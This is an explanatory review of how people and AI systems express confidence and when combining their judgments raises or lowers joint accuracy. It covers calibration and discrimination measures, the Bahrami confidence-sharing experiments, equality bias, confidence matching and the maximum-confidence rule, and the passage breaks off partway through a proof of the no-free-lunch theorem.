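# When expressed confidence helps or harms joint accuracy in human and AI decision pairs

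## What expressed confidence is and how a pair's accuracy is judged

Expressed confidence is how likely a person or an AI says its own answer is to be right. It matters most when two parties judge the same case and only one answer can result. For example, a doctor and an AI system might read the same lung scan. The doctor thinks the shadow on it is harmless and is 60% sure, while the AI classifies it as cancer with 90% confidence. Whoever decides whether to order a biopsy has to choose between the two answers.

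Choosing the AI's answer because its 90% is higher than the doctor's 60% assumes that the two numbers mean the same thing, and they may not. The AI may attach 90% to nearly every answer, including its mistakes, and the doctor may be so cautious that their "60%" answers are right nine times in ten. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. Fleming and Lau (2014) recount in *How to measure metacognition* that confidence ratings were a mainstay of early research on perception. People who study human–AI pairs have since borrowed the methods, along with several conflicting sets of terms.

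### The forms confidence takes

The simplest way to express confidence is as a percentage, but interpreting it requires knowing which answer it refers to and how many answers are possible. On a yes-or-no question, 50% is a guess, and an AI that puts the chance of cancer at 10% is 90% confident in "no cancer". With four possible diagnoses, a random guess has a 25% chance of being right, so a doctor who is 40% sure may still know something.

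Many experiments use a rating scale instead. In *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions* (Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues, 2025), the person and the AI each rate their confidence from 1 to 4. In ordinary conversation, people express confidence with phrases such as "probably" or "I'm not sure", and language models use the same phrases.

Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, call all of this explicit confidence and distinguish it from implicit confidence, which a researcher infers from the model's behaviour or internals. A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), so on a multiple-choice question a researcher can read off the probability of "B". On an open question, the researcher can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and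 read off the probability of "true". The researcher can also ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, use probes, which are small classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input and estimate whether its answer is correct.

A model's written statement of certainty doesn't have to match any of these readings. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the term "faithful uncertainty" for the case where it does match, so that "I am confident" means the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, though that answer could be wrong every time. In a pair, an internal probability becomes expressed confidence only when it reaches the other party or the rule that picks between them.

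### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the rate of being right. Of the answers a well-calibrated doctor gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. A doctor or AI is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its rate of being right, and underconfident if it is lower. A single scan isn't enough to check calibration. An AI that is 90% sure and wrong may still be perfectly calibrated, since one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be wrong.

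Discrimination, a different property, is how well confidence separates a party's right answers from its wrong ones. Two imaginary AIs that each read ten scans and get seven right show how much the two properties can differ.

The flat AI attaches 70% confidence to every answer and is right seven times in ten, so it is perfectly calibrated. But it has no discrimination, because its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong. A doctor who sees "70%" beside a scan can't tell from it whether this answer is more likely to be wrong than any other. Yona and colleagues make the same point with a constant 60%.

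The brash AI gives 99% confidence for its right answers and 90% for its wrong ones. Its calibration is very poor, since its average confidence is about 96% but its accuracy is 70%, and the answers it gives with 90% confidence are never right. Its discrimination is perfect, because anyone who knows this pattern can identify every wrong answer from the stated confidence.

Each property has a standard measure. For calibration, researchers often use the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

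ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of answers in the bin and N the number overall. The flat AI scores 0. The brash AI has seven answers with a gap of 1 point and three with a gap of 90, which makes 27.7 points.

For discrimination the measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve": the chance that a random right answer carries higher confidence than a random wrong one. Sarfati and colleagues describe it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer, put your money on the right one having the higher confidence, and the AUC is how often you win. Ties count as half a win, as in the formula that *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives:

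AUC = P(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ P(C⁺ = C⁻)

with C⁺ the confidence of a right answer and C⁻ that of a wrong one. With the flat AI every draw is a tie, so its AUC is 0.5, which is useless. With the brash AI you win every draw, and its AUC is 1. Most real parties fall somewhere between. Say a doctor rates confidence from 1 to 4, and her seven right answers carry the ratings 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2, her three wrong ones 3, 2 and 1. That makes 21 possible draws. She wins 15 and ties 4, so her AUC is 17/21, or about 0.81.

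The AUC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model that inflates all its confidences by the same amount keeps the same AUC (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, 2026). The AUC therefore works for the doctor's ratings, whereas the calibration of a "3" can't be judged until someone decides what rate of being right a 3 stands for. It also means that a listener can correct bad calibration by relabelling, for example by reading the brash AI's 99 as "right" and its 90 as "wrong". Relabelling doesn't help with the flat AI, because it has only one label. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, derive a formula that links an AI's discrimination to the accuracy of the person it advises.

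Discrimination is also called "metacognitive sensitivity", "type 2 sensitivity" or "resolution", and the AUC is also called "AUROC2". Nguyen and colleagues use AUROC2 to measure "confidence calibration", so what they call a well-calibrated AI is one that discriminates well. Perceptual sensitivity is different from metacognitive sensitivity. It is how fine a difference an observer can see, such as a slight difference in contrast between two patches.

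Li and Steyvers warn against confusing this AUC with the more familiar one in medicine and machine learning, which measures how well a system ranks sick patients above healthy ones. If the flat AI is right on 70% of sick patients and 70% of healthy ones, it scores 0.7 on the familiar AUC but still scores 0.5 on the one that compares its confidence in right and wrong answers.

The AUC has a weakness: it depends on how hard the task is. Someone who guesses every answer can't tell her lucky guesses from her unlucky ones, however self-aware she is, and a given person will look more discriminating on easy cases than on hard ones. Fleming and Lau therefore prefer a measure that compares a person's discrimination with the best that her task performance would allow. If a study reports only AUCs, a gap between two parties is most informative about their self-knowledge when they are about equally accurate.

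### Four yardsticks for a pair

Joint accuracy is the share of final answers that a pair gets right after using both parties' judgments. The better party is the one that is more accurate alone over the whole set of cases. Suppose that over 100 scans the doctor alone would get 70 right and the AI alone 80. The AI is then the better party, even though the doctor will be right on some scans that the AI gets wrong.

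| Yardstick | Joint accuracy is ... | Doctor 70%, AI 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the person alone | above the person's | above 70% |
| Complementarity | above the better party's | above 80% |
| Worse than the better party | below the better party's | below 80% |
| Worse than both | below the weaker party's | below 70% |

A pair that scores 75% is more accurate than the person alone but less accurate than the AI alone. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the AI could be left to decide by itself. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call an improvement on the person alone "human augmentation" and accept it as a sensible target where law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the decision to the AI. Otherwise, they say, one would just use the better of the two. They call complementarity "synergy", and Campagner, Cabitza and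 Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, use the same term for beating both the human and the AI.

If instead the doctor alone gets 80% and the AI 70%, a pair at 75% is still less accurate than the better party, but now the AI's help has made the doctor less accurate. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this "impairment". It is easy to miss when a study reports only the gap between the pair and the better party.

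Complementarity here means that the pair is strictly more accurate than its better member. Nguyen and colleagues require only that the pair be "at least as accurate", so a doctor who copies a more accurate AI on every scan meets their definition. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) set out the strict version in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, requiring the pair's error to be lower than either party's error alone. They acknowledge that this standard is relative and that it ignores the size of the gain and the time and effort needed to achieve it. For example, a doctor who is 52% accurate and an AI that is 55% accurate achieve complementarity by scoring 57% together, even though 57% is still low.

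The phrase "worse than either alone" causes confusion because it sounds like worse than both parties but often means only worse than the better one. Vaccaro and colleagues, summing up a review of 106 experiments, write that the groups "performed worse than either the human alone or the AI alone", though the same article reports that on average they did better than the human alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) measures pairs against whichever party did better, then describes a negative score as worse "than either humans or AI alone". The phrase is best avoided, since doing worse than both parties calls for a different explanation from doing worse than only the better one.

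### Three arrangements

Researchers have studied three ways of getting from two judgments to one answer.

The two parties can discuss the case until they agree. Each hears the other's answer and confidence, and either may change its answer. They may also settle on an answer that neither started with, as in Ferrario and colleagues' example of a classification with several categories.

In some pairs, one party advises and the other decides. Researchers usually study this with a judge-advisor experiment, in which a person answers, receives advice and may then revise the answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists two common measures of the advice's effect: how often people switch to the advice and, for numerical estimates, how far they move towards it (the weight of advice). In some studies, the person sees the AI's advice together with the case,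 without answering first. This is closer to how many people use AI, but it doesn't show what the person would have answered unaided. The person can also advise while the AI decides.

A fixed rule can also make the final decision instead of either party. The best-known example is the maximum-confidence rule, which takes the more confident party's answer in each case. If the AI is 90% confident that a biopsy is needed and the doctor is 60% confident that it isn't, the rule orders the biopsy, regardless of how reliable either confidence rating is. A doctor who receives the AI's 90% as advice can discount it.

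### Over-reliance and under-reliance

When the person decides, over-reliance is accepting an AI's wrong answers, and under-reliance is rejecting its right ones. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who under-relies by dismissing an accurate AI diagnosis. Both terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress that trust and reliance can differ, since a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

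The 100 scans show how these errors add up to joint accuracy. The doctor alone gets 70 right and the AI alone 80. Suppose both are wrong on the same 10. Then both are right on 60, only the AI is right on 20, and only the doctor is right on 10. If the doctor keeps every answer on which they agree, 60 scans are safely right and 10 are lost whatever happens, and the outcome turns on the 30 disagreements. Let o be the number of times the doctor gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and u the number of times she sticks to a wrong answer against the AI's right one. Then

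joint accuracy (in scans out of 100) = 90 − o − u

If the doctor copies the AI every time, o = 10 and u = 0, so the pair scores 80. If she always ignores it, o = 0 and u = 20, so the pair scores 70. For complementarity, she must make fewer than 10 errors of both kinds combined across the 30 disagreements, so she needs some sign of who is right on which scan, and confidence could be one.

To end up less accurate than both parties, she must make more than 20 errors in those 30. This is unlikely to happen by chance, since tossing a coin at each disagreement would give about 15 errors and a joint accuracy of 75%, halfway between the two parties. So a pair that keeps its agreed answers and still falls clearly below both parties is probably following a misleading signal, such as confidence that is higher on wrong answers than on right ones.

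The labels for these errors vary too. Campagner and colleagues tabulate all eight combinations of right and wrong for the human, the AI and the final decision. They call the error counted by o "detrimental over-reliance" and the one counted by u "detrimental self-reliance", and they reserve "under-reliance" for cases where the final decision differs from an answer the human and the AI had agreed on. The plain definition of over-reliance also includes the 10 scans on which both were wrong from the start, where listening to the AI did not reduce the doctor's accuracy.

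This scoring requires the true diagnosis, which nobody knows when the decision is due. In the lung scan example, suppose that both confidence figures are well calibrated, that the two judgments rest on independent evidence, and that cancer and no cancer were equally likely beforehand. The AI's 90% confidence in cancer gives odds of 9 to 1, and the doctor's 60% confidence in no cancer divides those odds by 1.5, leaving 6 to 1 in favor of cancer. The doctor should therefore follow the AI, but she will be wrong about one time in seven, and researchers will record each of those cases as over-reliance.

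## How two people combine confidence when they decide together

The odds calculation for the lung scan works because the doctor and the AI each report a calibrated probability. Two people who disagree about something they both saw rarely state probabilities. They say "I'm fairly sure it was the first one" and somehow settle on an answer. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) studied how much information people convey in such conversations, and whether it is enough to make the pair more accurate than its more accurate member.

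In these experiments, two people watched the same two displays, shown one after the other. Each display showed six striped patches in a ring for 85 milliseconds, and in one of the displays a single patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person first decided alone which display contained that patch. If their answers differed, the two talked until they agreed on one. In most of the experiments, they then learned who had been right.

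The researchers measured the perceptual sensitivity of each person and each pair. For each person, they plotted how often the answer was "second display" against the contrast difference between the displays. The resulting S-shaped curve is steeper for people who can answer correctly even when the difference is small, and its slope is the sensitivity, s. They plotted each pair's joint answers in the same way. A pair achieves complementarity when its slope is steeper than both partners' slopes.

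### Four models of what partners pass on

Bahrami and colleagues compared four models, each with a different assumption about what one partner can tell the other. The formulas give the highest sensitivity a pair could reach under each assumption. The last two columns show this value when the better partner has a sensitivity of 1 and the other has a sensitivity of 0.8 or 0.3.

| Model | What the partners pass on | Pair's sensitivity | 1 and 0.8 | 1 and 0.3 |
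|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | Answers only | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Follow the better | Answers only, but feedback teaches them who is better | max(s₁, s₂) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Confidence sharing | Answers and confidence | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| Full signal sharing | What each saw, and how noisy each one's sight is | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.28 | 1.04 |

If the partners settle every disagreement with a coin flip, the pair's curve is the average of their two curves. Its slope is then the average of their slopes, so the pair can't outperform the better partner. The full signal sharing model comes from research on how a single brain combines sight and touch. Sharing signals this way is hard for two people, because each would have to convey both the size of the contrast difference they saw and how reliable their vision is.

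The formula for confidence sharing is less obvious. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, explain it with two cricket umpires who disagree about whether a bowler's foot crossed the line. For the faint target, the steps are these:

1. Let c be the contrast difference between the displays, positive if the target is in the second and negative if it is in the first. Partner 1 sees x₁ = c + noise, where the noise has standard deviation σ₁, and answers "second" if x₁ is above zero. Sharper eyes mean a smaller σ₁, and the sensitivity s₁ is proportional to 1/σ₁.
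2. Partner 1 passes on only the signal divided by their own noise, z₁ = x₁/σ₁. Its sign is the answer and its size is the confidence. Partner 2 passes on z₂ = x₂/σ₂.
3. The pair adds the two and goes with the sign of z₁ + z₂.
4. Because of the division, z₁ equals c/σ₁ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and z₂ equals c/σ₂ plus noise of the same size. If the two partners' noise is independent, the sum is c(1/σ₁ + 1/σ₂) plus noise with a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = √2.
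5. Dividing the sum by √2 brings the noise back to 1. The pair therefore performs like a single observer with 1/σ = (1/σ₁ + 1/σ₂)/√2, or in terms of sensitivity,

s_pair = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

The problem arises at step 2, because a z of 2 can come from a strong signal and low sensitivity or from a weak signal and high sensitivity. The listener can't tell which, so the pair weights both z values equally. Someone who knew both sensitivities would multiply each z by its owner's sensitivity before adding. That gives a joint sensitivity of √(s₁² + s₂²), the same as full signal sharing, which never falls below the better partner's sensitivity.

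Suppose the better partner has a sensitivity of 1. If the other partner's sensitivity is 0.8, equal weighting gives the pair 1.27, almost as high as the 1.28 from optimal weighting. If it is 0.3, equal weighting gives the pair only 0.92, which is worse than the better partner would do alone. The pair and the better partner do equally well when (1 + r)/√2 = 1, where r is the lower sensitivity divided by the higher one. This gives r = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

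The break-even ratio compares sensitivities, and the matching gap in accuracy looks much smaller. If the better party is right 90% of the time at some contrast, a partner at the break-even ratio is right about 70% of the time. If the better party is right 80% of the time, the partner is right 64% of the time. The doctor at 70% and the AI at 80% have a sensitivity ratio of about 0.62. If lung scans behaved like these displays and were all equally difficult, sharing confidence would raise the pair's accuracy to about 83%. With a doctor at 60%, the pair's accuracy would be 78%, lower than the AI's alone.

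Combining the odds for the lung scan could only help, but sharing confidence can hurt in this model because "confidence" here isn't a calibrated probability. It reflects how strong an impression feels, but not how good the person is at the task in general. Suppose one partner can't see the targets at all. This partner's z is pure noise, but it still has a standard deviation of 1, so the partner sounds fairly sure about as often as someone with a little real evidence would. The formula puts the pair at 1/√2, or 0.71. A calibrated partner in the same position would say "50%" every time, and multiplying the odds would give that partner no influence.

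### What the four experiments ruled out

The first experiment used 15 pairs whose partners had similar sensitivities, with a ratio above 0.5. The pairs were clearly more sensitive than their better member, which neither the coin flip nor following the better member can explain. The experiment couldn't distinguish confidence sharing from full signal sharing, because the two formulas give nearly the same number for similar partners.

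To tell the models apart, Bahrami and colleagues needed partners who differed a lot in sensitivity. In their second experiment, with 11 pairs, they secretly added visual noise on randomly chosen trials to one partner's display, to both or to neither. When both partners had the same noise, or none, pairs again did better than their better member. When only one partner had noise, pairs showed no reliable gain over their better member and fell well short of what full signal sharing predicts. When the less sensitive partner had under 0.4 times the other's sensitivity, the pair usually did worse than its better member.

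The confidence-sharing model also predicts how much a pair should gain or lose. If r is the worse party's sensitivity divided by the better party's, then the pair's sensitivity divided by the better party's should be 0.71 + 0.71r. The line that best fitted the second experiment was 0.74 + 0.60r. On that line, a pair does as well as its better member when r is about 0.43, which is close to the predicted 0.41, though the fit rests on only 11 pairs. The researchers acknowledge that people might instead have conveyed both what they saw and how reliable they were, and then combined the information badly. They thought this unlikely because they never observed a pair talking about the two separately.

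For similar partners, the gain from deciding together came from communicating about each case, and feedback on past results could not replace it. In the third experiment, 14 pairs saw each other's choices but could not communicate anything else. When they disagreed, the computer picked one partner at random to decide, and both then learned the right answer. These pairs did no better than their better member, and significantly worse than confidence sharing allows. In the fourth experiment, 11 pairs talked but never found out who was right, and they still did better than their better member.

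Later work with the same kind of task has found gains close to those the confidence-sharing formula predicts. *Group decision-making is optimal in adolescence* (2018) reports results for 18 younger and 16 older pairs. In the younger pairs, the less sensitive member was on average 0.70 times as sensitive as the better one. The formula predicts that such pairs will be 1.20 times as sensitive as their better member, and they reached 1.13. In the older pairs, the average ratio between members was 0.76, the predicted gain was 1.24 times, and the pairs reached 1.25.

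Pairs don't need words to share confidence either. Pezzulo, Roche and Saint-Bauzel (2019), in *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, had 17 pairs settle disagreements by moving linked handles, so that each partner could feel how hard the other pushed. Pairs with a sensitivity ratio above 0.4 did better than their better member, while the few below 0.4 did worse than theirs. These differences in sensitivity occurred naturally, without added noise. The partner who moved first or pushed harder tended to get their way, which suggests that speed and force conveyed confidence. The pairs took about 3 seconds to agree, compared with about 14 for pairs who talked.

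### When partners could know who is better

In the 2010 experiment, the noise switched between partners, so neither could have learned whom to trust. Pairs with a consistent gap in performance might do better. Bahrami and colleagues tested this in their 2012 paper by giving the noise to the weaker partner throughout, with feedback after every trial. The 15 pairs who talked still did significantly worse than their better member. Another 15 pairs, who faced the same gap but exchanged ratings on a five-point confidence scale instead of talking, did about as well as their better member.

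The advantage of exchanging ratings over talking disappeared when both partners saw equally clear displays. Pairs who only talked gained the most, pairs who only exchanged ratings showed a gain too small to be reliable, and pairs who did both gained less than those who only talked. The researchers suspect that working out a rating takes attention away from the conversation. They attribute the failure of the unequal pairs to people's assumption, when they talk, that the other person's opinion is about as reliable as their own, which harms joint accuracy only when the partners differ in reliability.

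In his doctoral thesis, *On Confidence in Individual and Group Decision-Making*, Bang (2015) directly measured what he calls the equality bias, the tendency to weigh a partner's opinion as if both partners were about equally good at the task. The 98 pairs of male students did the faint-target task without talking. Each partner gave an answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5, and then both saw both responses. When they disagreed, the computer picked one of them to decide for the pair. The pair then received feedback.

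To estimate how much weight the decider gave the partner, Bang used a simple score:

score = p_self × r_self + γ × p_partner × r_partner

Here r is a person's confidence rating, negative for the first display and positive for the second, and p is that person's chance of being right, estimated from the feedback so far. The decider picks the second display if the score is above zero. Suppose you have been right 60% of the time and say "first" with confidence 4, while your partner has been right 80% of the time and says "second" with confidence 3. You contribute −2.4 to the score and your partner contributes 2.4γ, so you switch if γ is above 1 and stick if it is below. Bang found the γ that best matched each person's choices and compared it with the γ that would have made the pair most sensitive.

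Partners adjusted somewhat for their difference in ability, but the weaker ones still gave the stronger too little weight, and the stronger gave the weaker too much. In the first experiment, with 47 pairs from Denmark, Iran and China, the stronger partners followed the other's answer in 41% of the disagreements they decided, and the weaker partners in 50%. The pairs' answers were better when the stronger partner decided. Bang found no significant difference between the three countries.

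He then tried to remove the bias in three ways, but it persisted each time. Because poor memory might explain it, he showed 11 pairs a running score of both partners' accuracy after every trial. For another 23 pairs, he added noise to the weaker partner's displays in case the gap had been too small to notice. He also had 17 pairs bet real money, between £0.20 and £1, instead of giving a rating, in case people hadn't cared enough.

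The remaining explanations are social. The review *Making better decisions in groups* (2017) suggests that treating everyone as equal may avoid conflict or spread responsibility for a difficult decision. Bahrami and colleagues suggest that the weaker partner may also want to contribute something. None of these experiments distinguishes between these explanations.

### Confidence matching

Equality bias affects how people weigh a partner's confidence, but people also change the confidence they express. A shared confidence scale is hard to establish. When Bang asked 154 people what chance of being right they meant by phrases such as "pretty sure" and "absolutely sure", they mostly ranked the phrases in the same order but gave them very different percentages. If one partner habitually reports a confidence of 5 and the other 2, the pair will keep following the first, regardless of who is right.

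Bang found that partners handle this with a shortcut he calls confidence matching. They drift towards the same average confidence and use each rating about as often as their partner does, rather than solving the problem by learning what each other's ratings mean. He had 30 pairs in Tehran do the faint-target task both alone and together, rating their confidence from 1 to 6. In the joint version, the more confident answer automatically became the pair's answer (the maximum-confidence rule), so partners could influence the outcome only through their ratings.

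The correlation between partners' average confidence, after allowing for accuracy, rose from a weak 0.28 when they worked alone to 0.69 when they worked together. A high rating from one partner also tended to raise the other's rating on the next trial. The gap in accuracy between partners grew slightly, from 5 to 7 percentage points, so they weren't becoming equally accurate. Average confidence hardly changed (3.00 alone, 2.94 together), so they weren't trying to sound more confident than each other either. In two further experiments, each with 15 pairs in Oxford, confidence matching persisted over 384 trials and on a continuous scale.

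Whether matching helps depends on how accurate the two partners are. If they are equally accurate, they should have the same average confidence, since a 4 then means roughly the same from either of them. If one is much more accurate, the other should be less confident on average. Matching removes that difference, which makes their ratings misleading. Suppose the stronger partner's "4" answers are right 85% of the time and the weaker partner's "5" answers are right 70% of the time. If the pair follows the more confident answer, they will choose the weaker partner's 5 over the stronger partner's 4, even though it is less likely to be right.

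Bang fitted a model to each of the 60 pairs and computed the joint accuracy they would reach with other average confidences. The best combination of average confidences gave a joint accuracy about 5 percentage points higher than the worst for the most similar partners, and about 10 points higher for the most dissimilar. In the real pairs, the more accurate partner was slightly more confident, but the confidence gap did not widen as it should have when the accuracy gap was larger. More similar partners came closer to their best possible joint accuracy.

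Matching also helps when the less accurate partner starts out more confident, because it reduces that partner's influence. In a fourth experiment, Bang told 38 people that they were working with others in the room, but a computer generated their partners. Some of these partners were more accurate than the participant (about 79% against 72%) and some less (about 65%), and either kind could be timid or confident. In the first group of 19, people averaged 2.7 on the confidence scale when working alone. With an inaccurate but confident partner, who averaged 4.6, they rose to 3.6, which roughly halved the gap in confidence. But they also rose to 3.3 with an accurate and confident partner, and so gained influence over someone they should have deferred to. Bang's simulations predict that the first shift helps the pair and the second harms it. Some people didn't match their partner's confidence because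 they always tried to dominate the joint decision, and others opted out of it.

Matching a partner's expressed confidence is sensible when two people don't know which of them is better, but a poor habit once they know. It also makes expressed confidence harder to interpret, because a person may change their rating without feeling any surer. To tell these cases apart, *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching* (2025) used the amount of extra information people sought as a sign of their private confidence. Without feedback, people matched their partner's ratings and changed how much information they sought. With feedback and a fixed rule for the joint decision, they matched the ratings but sought as much information as before, which suggests that only their expressed confidence had changed.

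### If one partner is an AI

The people in these experiments had a human partner or believed they did, so the results apply to an AI partner only where the same assumptions hold. Confidence sharing assumes that the listener can't tell a strong signal from low noise. With an AI the listener may be able to, because a hospital can measure the AI's accuracy on thousands of past scans before any doctor works with it. If the doctor's accuracy is also known, the pair can weight each party's confidence in proportion to that party's reliability, which raises the maximum joint accuracy to that of full signal sharing. But people may not weight confidence correctly even when they have this information. Bang's pairs who saw a running score of their accuracy made too little use of it. This bias might shrink with a machine if the pairs were being polite, but it probably won't if people find it hard to accept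 that they are the weaker party.

A person and an AI may also differ in ability much more than two students do. The adolescent pairs were on average comfortably above the break-even ratio, but a person and an AI need not be. The break-even ratio of 0.41 also assumes that the two parties' noise is independent. If a blurred scan misleads both of them in the same way, a second opinion helps less. With a correlation of 0.5 between their noise, the derivation above gives (s₁ + s₂)/√3, and the break-even ratio rises to 0.73. A doctor who is right 70% of the time would then slightly reduce the accuracy of an AI that is right 80% of the time.

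Finally, two people develop a common confidence scale by each adjusting to the other. If an AI doesn't adjust its stated confidence to its partner, only the person adjusts, and their confidence may well drift towards the AI's. By Bang's reasoning, that would help a doctor and an AI of similar accuracy, but it would hurt if the AI were much more accurate and a doctor who had been suitably hesitant began to sound just as sure.

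## Taking the answer of the more confident party

A hospital that doesn't trust its doctors to weigh an AI's confidence correctly could use the maximum-confidence rule and adopt whichever answer comes with the higher confidence. The rule requires no discussion and no record of who has been right. Bang used it to settle joint decisions in Tehran, but the partners there saw each other's ratings and adjusted their own. If the parties never see each other's ratings, the result depends only on how confident each was alone.

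On a question with two possible answers, the rule affects the answer only when the parties disagree. For the doctor and the AI with the 100 scans, the more confident party must be right in more than 20 of the 30 disagreements to achieve complementarity. Two equally accurate parties would each be right in half of their disagreements, so the more confident one would need to be right in only more than half. Complementarity is therefore easier to achieve with this rule when the parties are similarly accurate.

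### Pairs who never met

The psychologist Asher Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, tested the rule on people who worked alone. He gave 38 people the faint-target task that Bahrami and colleagues had used, and they rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. He then put people with similar accuracy into 19 virtual pairs and, on each trial, took the answer of the more confident member, a method he called "maximum-confidence slating". Because some people habitually give higher ratings than others, he first rescaled everyone's ratings to the same average and spread, though the raw ratings produced the same pattern.

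The better members of these pairs were right 67.82% of the time on average, and the worse members 66.98%. The more confident answers were right 69.88% of the time, and in 18 of the 19 pairs they were right more often than the better member's answers. The less confident answers were right 64.93% of the time.

Sorting a pair's answers by confidence doesn't change how many of them are right, so the more confident and less confident answers together have the same average accuracy as the two people. Taking the more confident answer therefore beats the better member if the accuracy gap between the more and less confident answers is wider than the gap between the two people. Here the first gap was about 5 points and the second about 1 point. When Koriat added a third person to each pair and took the most confident of the three answers, accuracy rose to 71.88%.

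Koriat found the same pattern when people judged which of two European countries had the larger area or population. So a pair can gain from confidence without any conversation. But he had matched the members of his faint-target pairs closely, so that result can't show how the rule works for a pair with very different abilities.

### Questions that most people get wrong

Koriat also reanalysed two experiments in which people judged which of two irregular lines was longer, or which of two shapes had the larger area. Many of the items were chosen because most people get them wrong. He formed 39 virtual pairs and analysed the items most participants got right separately from those most got wrong.

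On the items most people got right, taking the more confident member's answer scored 85.87%, compared with 82.48% for the better member. On the items most people got wrong, it scored 19.87%, compared with 26.60% for the better member, 25.16% for the worse one, and 31.89% for taking the *less* confident answer. Koriat's sorting of the items meant that everyone would score badly on the second set, but the rule scored below both members because the more confident member was wrong more often when the two disagreed.

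Koriat argues that confidence tracks how many other people would give the same answer, rather than whether the answer is true. He assumes that people answer a question by sampling clues from memory or from what they see, and feel more confident when more of those clues agree. Because people mostly share the same pool of clues, the answer that most of the clues favour is both more popular and given with more confidence.

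He illustrates this with capital cities. The more confident of two people is probably right if they disagree about whether Norway's capital is Oslo or Copenhagen, but probably wrong if they disagree about whether Australia's is Canberra or Sydney.

One mechanism can produce both results. Suppose 70% of the clues people have about Australia's capital point to Sydney and the rest to Canberra. Each person samples five clues, goes with the majority, and is more confident when more of the clues agree. About 84% of people will then say Sydney and 16% Canberra. All five clues will agree for 20% of those who say Sydney, but for only 1.5% of those who say Canberra. If we pair people at random, take the more confident answer and toss a coin for ties, accuracy falls from 16% to 10%. If 70% of the clues about Norway's capital point to Oslo, the same calculation raises accuracy from 84% to 90%.

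Koriat points out that someone who can't tell which questions are misleading can still benefit overall from taking the more confident member's answer. In the line and shape experiments, this rule scored 3.4 points higher than the better member on items most people got right and 6.7 points lower on items most people got wrong. At those rates, it would help as long as misleading items made up less than about a third of the total.

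The rule also helps little unless the two parties' answers differ enough. Koriat had people repeat the line and shape tasks a week later, then took the more confident of each person's two answers. On the items most people got right, this gave an accuracy of 82.54%, only slightly above the person's average of 81.24%. He attributes the small gain to the similarity between the two sets of answers. A person's two decisions had a correlation of 0.63, compared with only 0.02 for the decisions of two different people.

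### Why calibration is not enough

Taking the more confident party's answer can be unsafe when that party is overconfident, like people who are sure that Sydney is Australia's capital. The following 35 yes-or-no cases show that it can also be unsafe when both parties are well calibrated.

| Cases | Person | AI | Truth | Answer under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Yes, 90% | Yes, 90% | Yes | Yes (right) |
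| 3 | Yes, 90% | No, 60% | No | Yes (wrong) |
| 3 | No, 60% | Yes, 90% | No | Yes (wrong) |
| 2 | No, 60% | No, 60% | Yes | No (wrong) |

The person answers "yes" with 90% confidence in 30 cases and is right in 27 of them. In the other five, the person answers "no" with 60% confidence and is right in three. The AI has the same record, so both are perfectly calibrated, and each is right in 30 of the 35 cases (86%). The more confident answer is right in only 27 cases (77%), while the less confident answer is right in 33.

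Both parties also have some discrimination, with an AUC of 0.65. The problem is that the answers a party gives with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten overall, but never in the six disagreements. Calibration is averaged over all cases, while the rule affects the answer only when the parties disagree.

The odds calculation for the lung scan in the first section did not have this problem because it treated the doctor's and the AI's evidence as independent. In the 35 cases, one party's hesitant "no" is a sign that the other's confident "yes" is wrong, but neither party's own confidence shows this.

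### The no-free-lunch theorem

It would be natural to look for a better rule, such as averaging the two probabilities. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that no such rule can be safe for every set of cases. They make these assumptions:

- Each question has two possible answers, and only the share of right answers counts.
- Every party is perfectly calibrated.
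- The rule uses only the stated probabilities and always gives the same answer for the same probabilities.

They call a rule "reliable" if, on every set of cases, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate party. This is a much lower standard than complementarity. They prove that a reliable rule must essentially always follow the same party. Any other rule, including averaging, majority votes among several parties and the maximum-confidence rule, will do worse than every party on some set of cases.

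The proof constructs cases on which a given rule fails. For the maximum-confidence rule, it works like this:

1. Pick a disagreement in which the rule goes against the AI. For example, the person says "yes" with 90% confidence and the AI says "no" with 60%, so the pair answers "yes".
2. Create 3 cases in which the parties give exactly these responses and the truth is "no". The rule gets all 3 wrong.
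3. Add 27 cases in which the truth is "yes" and the AI is certain of it. The person can't tell these from the first 3, and so says "yes" with 90% confidence in all 30.
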